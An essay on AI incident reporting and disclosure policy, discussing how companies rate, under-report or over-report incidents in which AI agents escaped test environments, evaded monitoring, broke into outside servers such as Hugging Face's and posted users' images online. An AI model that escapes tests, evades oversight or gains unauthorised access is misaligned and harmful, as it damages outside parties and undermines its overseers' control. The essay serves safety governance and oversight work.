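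A company can also rate an incident low by counting only its own losses. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customer data, product functionality or availability, although the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

Companies also tend to make their first ratings in a hurry. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. It later withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes later reports from both companies that went further than their first accounts. Neither revision made the incidents look milder, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

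Discouraging early disclosure for this reason would be a mistake, since other companies could act on Anthropic's July post even though its severity judgement was wrong.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. In each, a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to escape a test environment or avoid monitoring. Some episodes happened in testing and others in the real world. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes weren't known to have caused real-world harm.

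The number is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The total depends more on how much the companies test and what they count as problematic than on how much damage agents have done.

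The episodes are not necessarily trivial, because "not known to have caused harm" may mean that investigators looked and found none, or that nobody has looked yet. Mills also describes incidents disclosed the same week that did affect outsiders, including OpenAI's agents posting 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A published figure would be more useful if it separated the episodes that investigators have cleared from those still waiting for review.

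### Do research exemptions cover these incidents?

The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four intrusions all happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report such incidents.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulation. These companies intended to stay inside a simulation and failed, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. It is also harder to use for a model already on sale, and it doesn't protect anyone from hacking laws. In California the question hardly matters, because nobody was injured and the losses were far below the state's threshold.

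An exemption for research makes sense when an experiment can affect only the laboratory, but it makes less sense once an agent has broken into somebody else's servers. A narrower rule could keep the exemption for incidents that stay inside the test and require a report as soon as an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system.

### Pressure on staff and evaluators

An employee has to raise a problem before a company can notice or disclose it, and that employee may suffer personally for doing something that mostly benefits other people. Outside evaluators face a milder version of this risk, since they need the company's permission to come back.

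OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such cases. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) dates the first news of the dismissals to 1 October.

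OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the details.

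The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had permission to use the mailbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove her access, and accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. They also write that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. All three deny being the source of a leak to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor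 its models.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel findings private, and a company must be able to punish staff who mishandle secrets. But the effect on reporting doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The researchers argue that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An employee who has to guess may say less to an outside investigator. Nobody has published data on whether that happened.

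Written permission would reduce employees' guesswork about what they may share. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with the investigators. An employee can later point to that rule, which is much safer than relying on a manager's memory of what they agreed.

### Who gains from a high rating?

Some people instead have an incentive to over-report incidents or rate them too high, including security vendors such as the one behind the Agent Incident Registry. Researchers who find flaws often get larger rewards and more attention for a "critical" flaw than for a "medium" one.

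Critics of AI companies can make a figure sound worse by renaming it. Marcus (2026) repeated the Axios figure under the headline *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, where the word "toll" makes it sound like a casualty count. Marcus acknowledged that most of the episodes had no known real-world harm, and fairly asked about the others, but many people read only headlines.

A company can benefit from comparing its incidents with a rival's. When Anthropic disclosed its intrusions, it praised OpenAI for publishing a report, then listed ways in which Anthropic's own incidents were different. For example, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection that someone had left open. That difference is real and relevant to severity, but it also favoured Anthropic, which is a good reason to have somebody else make the comparison.

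AI companies might even gain from exaggerating their own incidents, because breaking into a well-defended company shows that a model is capable. A security executive quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) accused the leading AI companies of "fear-mongering". But Armadin, a security start-up, told Axios that it had seen the same behaviour in its own tests, including an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a basic exercise. Behaviour can be both common and serious, so seeing it elsewhere doesn't show that the companies exaggerated.

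These biases are unlikely to cancel out because they affect different incidents. Outsiders can over-rate only incidents that have become public, but a company can under-rate one that nobody else knows about. Well-known incidents may therefore have inflated scores while many others have none.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has the best-known remedy for fear of reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

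The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who files a report within ten days of an accidental violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

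In the model, the immunity lowers *C*, which can matter more than a large penalty for silence. Suppose a regulator fined the company in the earlier example €500,000 for any incident it reported. Reporting would then cost €900,000, more than the €600,000 expected cost of concealment. Limited immunity removes the extra fine but keeps the penalty for silence.

NASA's scheme now receives thousands of reports a month, which suggests that many people trust it. The scheme has no comparison group, so we can't tell from the number of reports how much of this is due to immunity and how much to confidentiality or habit.

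Copying the aviation reporting scheme for AI agents would be hard. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but AI engineers don't have licences and mostly fear losing their jobs, so their employers would have to make a promise too, not to fire them for reporting. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous, because only a few companies train the most capable models. A report that an agent had taken over a software server during a hacking test would identify OpenAI almost immediately, even without a name on it.

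### Does compulsory reporting work?

There is fairly clear evidence from data protection that a legal duty can increase reporting. In May 2018, new European rules began requiring organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received 3,311 reports in the year to March 2018 and 13,840 in the following year. The number of breaches is very unlikely to have quadrupled in a year, so most of the increase probably came from the law and the publicity around it.

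The increase also made more work for the regulator. In its review of the first year, it found that fewer than one in five of the cases it had closed required any action from the organisation. Catching those cases may justify the extra work, but an office for AI incidents would need the staff to do it.

Organisations that use AI agents may under-report incidents for the same reasons hospitals do. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, compared hospitals' internal reports with harm that doctors had identified from medical records. Staff had reported about 14% of the harmful events. For about 62% of these events, administrators said that staff hadn't seen them as something to report. For another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but hadn't this time.

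Organisations may also under-report incidents because staff don't recognise them as reportable. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June, when responders saw the warning signs but didn't think they called for stopping the test. Heavier penalties do little in such cases. A short list of events that staff must always report, such as any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whatever the damage, would probably help more.

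### Protecting people who speak up

California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's rules, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would be of limited help to an employee whose job is to share evidence with one, although other employment laws might apply.

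Research on corporate fraud suggests that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough to get employees to report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large frauds in the United States. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

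The healthcare comparison isn't an experiment, and other differences between industries may explain part of the gap. Rewards would also give whistleblowers more reason to rate incidents high. A programme for AI could reduce that problem by paying for evidence that investigators confirm and not basing the amount on the whistleblower's own severity rating.

### Investigators from outside

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data.

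The Hugging Face investigation was much more limited. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. That is reassuring about this report, but the company still decides who investigates, for how long and whether they return. Air crash investigators work for the government, and an airline can't turn them away.

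Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks at first and can continue if both sides agree. Anthropic found the January intrusion while preparing files for METR, before the investigation was complete. An outside investigator can apparently improve detection just by asking for records. This is only one case, but it is unusually direct evidence because Anthropic had already searched for such incidents and missed this one.

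### Asking the people affected

Victims and bystanders can notice things that a developer misses, and they have less reason to keep quiet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and a student helped to stop the UK AI Security Institute's agent.

Healthcare research supports asking the people affected. Weissman, Schneider and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Patient-Reported Hospital Adverse Events with Medical Record Review*, interviewed 998 recently discharged patients and also checked their records. The interviews identified at least one harmful event for 23% of the patients, and the records for only 11%. Some patients may have blamed their care for problems with other causes, but the records clearly missed many harmful events.

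Affected people can't report incidents they don't know about. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a press report that OpenAI couldn't notify the users whose images its agents had posted. Even Hugging Face, which has its own security team, didn't know which company to contact. A public reporting office should therefore accept reports about an unidentified agent and have the power to ask developers whether the agent was theirs.

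### More reports without more harm

If these remedies work, reported incidents will rise, and many people will conclude that agents are becoming more dangerous. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in one year and organisations report 10% of them. The next year, a new law raises the reporting rate to 40%, while better safeguards reduce incidents to 800. Reports increase from 100 to 320, even though incidents fell by a fifth.

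A high reporting rate can be a good sign. In *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals*, Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have staff with more positive views of how their hospital handled safety. They found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates.

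Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that American disclosure laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but it suggests that disclosure can increase while harm falls.

Reports can rise because harm is rising or because a company has become more open. Telling which requires a measure of incidents that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them. Outside auditors could read a random sample of agents' logs each year and compare their findings with the company's reports. Because serious incidents can be as rare as one in 23,500 runs, the auditors would also need to search the full set of logs for warning signs, as Anthropic eventually did. If the audits find a steady rate of incidents while reports triple, the company has become more open and its agents are probably no more dangerous.
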